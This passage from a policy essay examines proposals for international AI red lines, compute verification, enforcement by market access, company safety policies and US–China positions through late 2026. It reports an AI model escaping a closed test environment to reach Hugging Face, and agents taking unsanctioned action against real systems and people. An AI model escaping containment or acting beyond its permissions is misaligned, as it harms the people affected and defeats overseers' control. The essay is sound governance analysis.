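By late 2026 researchers had turned to auditing companies' use of computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, on how much computing power goes to research and how much to serving customers. He argues that almost any limit on AI research needs something like this, because the simplest way to cheat is to do the prohibited work on computers that nobody is monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI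 via Compute Reallocation*, think a basic audit would be too easy to defeat but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be impressive, but for a company with a million chips it still amounts to 60,000 chips, more than enough for a secret project.

The verification hardware was still not ready by December. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that a treaty to pause training would, for now, probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

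### Inspections and secrets

Better technology might not be enough to verify a crossing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from a dispute in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but they were also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting.

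Daley expects the same trouble with AI. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A government that worries about this will restrict access. That leaves more doubt about cheating, which opponents of the agreement will use to demand more access, making the government more worried. Better analysis software helps the monitor catch cheats, but it also helps the monitor infer secrets from the same data, so it doesn't break the cycle.

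His remedy, which he calls "filterability", is a monitoring channel that reveals whether the inspected side is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected side should also be able to check what the monitor kept. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs, which is much less than the Beijing statement asks for. Inspectors checking the five red lines would have to test the models directly, and a leading model is about the most valuable secret a laboratory has. The sealed environments that Scher and Thiergart describe are meant to allow such tests while keeping the model secret, but they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

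The history offers two reasons for some hope. First, states often sign agreements that they cannot check. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, though its researchers consider such agreements fragile. Second, preparation can come before political will. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, but they still recommend doing the technical work now. Daley points out that a group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he doubts that AI can wait that long.

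### Leaving the proof to developers

Supporters of red lines answer much of this by arguing that developers must show their models are safe. The Beijing signatories took this view, and Russell, who was one of them, repeats it in a statement on a US Senate website. At a briefing on the Global Call in September 2025, he said that companies can comply by not building what they cannot show to be safe. A year later, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he compared AI models to new aircraft, which enter service only after they have passed every test and the government has certified them, even if that takes more than a year.

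Russell's rule is a good answer to the complaint that regulators lack the tests to prove a violation, because it doesn't require them to prove one. A missing test counts against the developer, who is also best placed to invent it.

It is less clear that any developer could meet the burden. Aircraft makers can accept strict certification because they know how to build an aircraft that passes, but Communications of the ACM reports that Yoshua Bengio, another Beijing signatory, has said today's researchers "don't know how to design AI that won't harm people". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

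Whether a developer can show that its model hasn't crossed the cyberattack line depends on how capable the model is. The developer of a weak model can show that it fails even the easy steps of a cyberattack when skilled people do their best to help it, and a sensible regulator should accept that. The developer of a strong model can't show this, and arguing that the model refuses to attack anyone or that safeguards would stop it isn't enough, because the Beijing line is about what a system is able to do. The rule would in effect ban the most capable models until somebody finds a better kind of proof. Russell seems content with that. Others may be too, but supporters should say openly that they are proposing a moratorium, because many people who like the sound of "red lines" might not support one.

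A regulator could relax the rule by accepting rigorous experiments in place of proof, as the Beijing wording allows. It could also regulate how companies build and release models, which Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the required tests and waited for the results, even when nobody can show that the model is safe. In either case, somebody has to decide how much remaining risk to accept, as the United States and the Soviet Union had to in 1963.

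The burden of proof also applies only to developers who come forward. A laboratory that trains a model in secret submits no evidence, and the only ways to catch it are the chip counts, inspections and informants that Daley expects governments to resist.

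## Who would enforce the lines, and whether governments agree with them

A failed test or a damning inspection report stops nothing unless someone with legal power acts on it, and the Beijing statement gives no one that power. No state signed it, so a government can ignore it without breaking a promise, and a court could apply it only after a legislature made it law.

For now, bodies that already have some relevant power step in after the event. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen US state attorneys general responded with demands to preserve evidence, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking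 unsanctioned action against real systems and people. It is debatable which of these incidents crossed a Beijing line, but the answer would have had no legal effect.

### Market access as a penalty

The only penalty in the Beijing roadmap is loss of market access for countries whose AI rules fail an international audit, but the signatories didn't name an auditor. The closest working model is probably the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' anti-money-laundering rules and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with a listed country as riskier, which costs that country money, and governments have changed their laws to get off the list. But the task force has never listed the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for the AI red lines. The countries on its blacklist in recent years have been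 North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

It is also hard to see who would exclude AI from countries whose rules fail an audit. As Schwab and colleagues put it, most other countries have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. If Brazil shut out American AI because American rules had failed an audit, Brazilian firms would lose access to some of the world's best models, while American developers would still have many other markets.

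A bloc as large as the European Union has more leverage, though writers disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that complying with AI rules is "divisible": a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety paperwork only where the law requires it. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be too expensive. The reply fits the Beijing lines better, because paperwork cannot remove a model's ability to copy itself. But a developer could sell Europe a weaker model and keep the stronger one at home, so the dangerous system would still exist outside the European market.

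The United States and China could in theory exclude each other, but they already do to some extent, so the threat of exclusion would carry less weight. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the two countries' détente. The same month, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused them of forming "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. If China failed a safety audit, Beijing would probably make the same accusation, and Washington would be unlikely to react better if the United States failed one.

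Chinese developers also release many of their models for anyone to download. These models can spread without market access, and a country that depends on one has little reason to punish its developer.

### What the Venice statement added

Six months after the Beijing meeting, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice, set out some of the missing enforcement arrangements. It proposes an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that each state adopts a minimum set of measures, including registering models and setting tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response.

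Each developer would then have to show its own national authority that its systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in" the Beijing statement. The scientists also wanted early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. A model that stayed under these thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by quantitative analysis that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued or the model was released.

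This improves on the Beijing text, which never attached a consequence to a particular model. Here the consequence applies before a model crosses the red line. A laboratory whose safety case fails would know that it has to stop.

Much still depends on the developer's home government, however. American and Chinese companies would each answer to their own country's authority, which would have to decide whether to hold back a national champion. If it chose not to, other states would have to rely on penalties, and the example IDAIS gives again concerns market access. The approval requirement is also worded as something states "could" impose. For a model that has already crossed a line, the text proposes contingency plans, which the authorities have not yet written.

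### Leaving enforcement to the companies

No government enforces the lines, so companies' own safety policies are the nearest substitute. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish policies that list which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Both companies once included self-replication among these capabilities, but downgraded it within about a year of the Beijing meeting.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. The earlier version had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and keep itself running. The revision turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on safeguards, but stricter safeguards would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic kept a binding threshold for models that can automate AI research.

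OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The original, from December 2023, covered self-replication under "model autonomy", one of the categories whose risk scores decided whether OpenAI could release a model. The new version made self-replication a "research category", which OpenAI studies but which does not hold up a release. OpenAI said that it now tracks a capability only if the harm it could do is plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either sudden or impossible to undo, and that the research categories did not yet meet that standard.

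Both decisions had some justification. A model that can copy itself but do little else poses little risk of catastrophe, and both companies kept thresholds for AI that improves AI, which is the other half of the same Beijing line. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is also close to what critics of the Beijing wording have asked for. But each company could make the change without anyone else's agreement, which makes its thresholds company policy rather than red lines, and the public learns of a new version when the company publishes it.

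Later voluntary arrangements have the same weakness. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Company leaders have been wary of firmer commitments. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2025 Global Call, but none of the three chief executives did, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

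### What governments have said for themselves

The Beijing meeting seemed at the time to have more official backing than its legal status suggests, because senior Chinese officials attended and reportedly reacted with enthusiasm. Press coverage treated this as tacit endorsement, but officials attend many meetings whose conclusions their governments never adopt. What leaders have since said in their own names is better evidence of whether governments agree with the red lines.

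In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She also warns against reading too much into it, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and it isn't clear that China's leaders are worried about AI systems with goals of their own.

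Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and ties it to progress at Chinese laboratories. While their models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Lu thinks that now the models are close to the frontier, China has more reason to show that it shares the concerns of people like the Global Call's signatories. But China still places only modest requirements on the models themselves.

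In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is about as close as an official Chinese publication has come to the fears behind the Beijing statement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. A government could therefore accept the warning and still try to develop superintelligence before its rivals.

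The American position is less encouraging for supporters of red lines, and less consistent. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, Xi asked for the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control. A day later, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". China's record of their meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

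Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree* that the Chinese and US governments decided in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

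An incident channel is useful because a government that suspects a runaway AI system in the other country will want someone to call, but the channel does not prohibit anything. The military understanding resembles a red line, but it limits how armed forces use AI, which none of the five Beijing lines covers.

### Countries without a leading developer

The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined have mostly not written the red lines into their own laws, even though most governments have neither country's reason to race. They prohibit uses far more often than capabilities, and only 22 percent of the provisions that the researchers found are in binding law. Almost every body set up to evaluate AI models lacks the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated.

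Schwab and colleagues think these countries could close many of the gaps at home, without waiting for a global agreement on which capabilities to ban. They also cite the writer Anton Leicht, who is more pessimistic. He argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that sees control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and he wants middle powers to focus on how people use the models. That may be realistic, but it gives up almost entirely on red lines on capabilities.

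Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers collected before a 2026 session on international AI governance. Governments were the only group to rank building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Prioritising capacity is understandable for poorer countries that fear missing out on AI altogether, but it means that the two dozen scientists in Beijing were not voicing a view that most governments already held.

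### The case for starting without governments

Supporters reply that unofficial talks are supposed to run ahead of governments. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, which first brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. He credits the conferences with influencing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and three nuclear agreements: the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

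The comparison with Pugwash is fair, and it answers the complaint that the Beijing statement was pointless because it bound nobody, since the Pugwash scientists had no power to bind anybody either. But Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge, and Pugwash's influence is hard to measure because governments had strong reasons of their own to sign the treaties. Those treaties also took years. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came fifteen years after it. At the faster pace, IDAIS, which first met in 2023, would have its first treaty in 2029.

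A related reply is that norms come before treaties, because governments find it easier to ban something once enough respectable people call it unacceptable. As some evidence for this, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) reports that more than 27 national leaders backed a joint call in September 2026 to keep AI "under human control". Few scientists would have predicted that in 2023. Yet the norm gets vaguer as it spreads. A tester can try to find out whether a model can copy itself, but "under human control" expresses a hope, and a government can endorse it without having to tell a company to stop.

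Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, offers a more practical answer to the distrust between Washington and Beijing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments set their values aside and agree only on the catastrophes neither wants. These include autonomous replication, systems that speed up the development of their successors, evasion of oversight, and biological or cyber harm, which is nearly the Beijing list without power seeking. The governments would agree on early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which steps in development must slow or pause when those signs appear. They would not need to trust each other if cheating were likely enough to be caught and the consequences were serious enough.

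The following calculation illustrates that condition, using numbers that are not Wagman's. Let *G* be what a country gains by cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. A country gains on average from cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* is larger than *pL*, so it does better to comply once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). Inspectors therefore need to catch cheats more than half the time if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than 90 percent of the time if the gain is nine times the loss.

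For AI, the gain from cheating could be enormous, and the penalties proposed so far are small or unspecified. Because inspection is imperfect, a pact would need an *L* much larger than lost sales. Wagman's best point is about the gain. If a secret project might escape the control of the country running it, cheating is worth less, and a government that believes this needs less policing. So it matters whether Xi and Trump mean the same thing by losing control, and whether either believes it will happen.

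### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". As of 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such lines, and there is no sign that they will by the deadline.

Scientists and officials who want red lines have asked for them in different ways this year. The IDAIS declaration from London in April has the most workable version, with thresholds and a "legal compact", but it also came from an unofficial meeting, and governments would have to sign the compact.

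In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines. Stanciuc reports that Türk addressed both the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains. Including the second group was shrewd because a country that makes chips, or the machines for making them, can withhold something the leading developers need, whereas an ordinary customer can only stop buying. Türk also gave examples of AI that is "too powerful", including a system that escapes its testing environment. By that standard, OpenAI had crossed a line two months earlier.

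Later that month, organisations including the French Center for AI Safety, which had initiated the Global Call, issued the statement published by AI Safety Connect. They recalled the deadline and asked governments to open negotiations "now", a fairly clear admission that negotiations had not begun with three months left. The request had also become narrower. They mainly demanded a limit on AI that improves itself, with a common threshold that independent experts verify and an authority that can enforce it.

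In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the Beijing signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. The Beijing text rules out such models, but the October signatories assume they exist and ask developers to keep them off outside networks at first. This is a considerable retreat, though probably a sensible one. Even these measures face opposition. Reuters reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems, and that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, blames the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering.

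The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles, which Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others helped to draw up, appeared on 4 December and call for humans always to stay in control of AI. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs both the United States and China on board.
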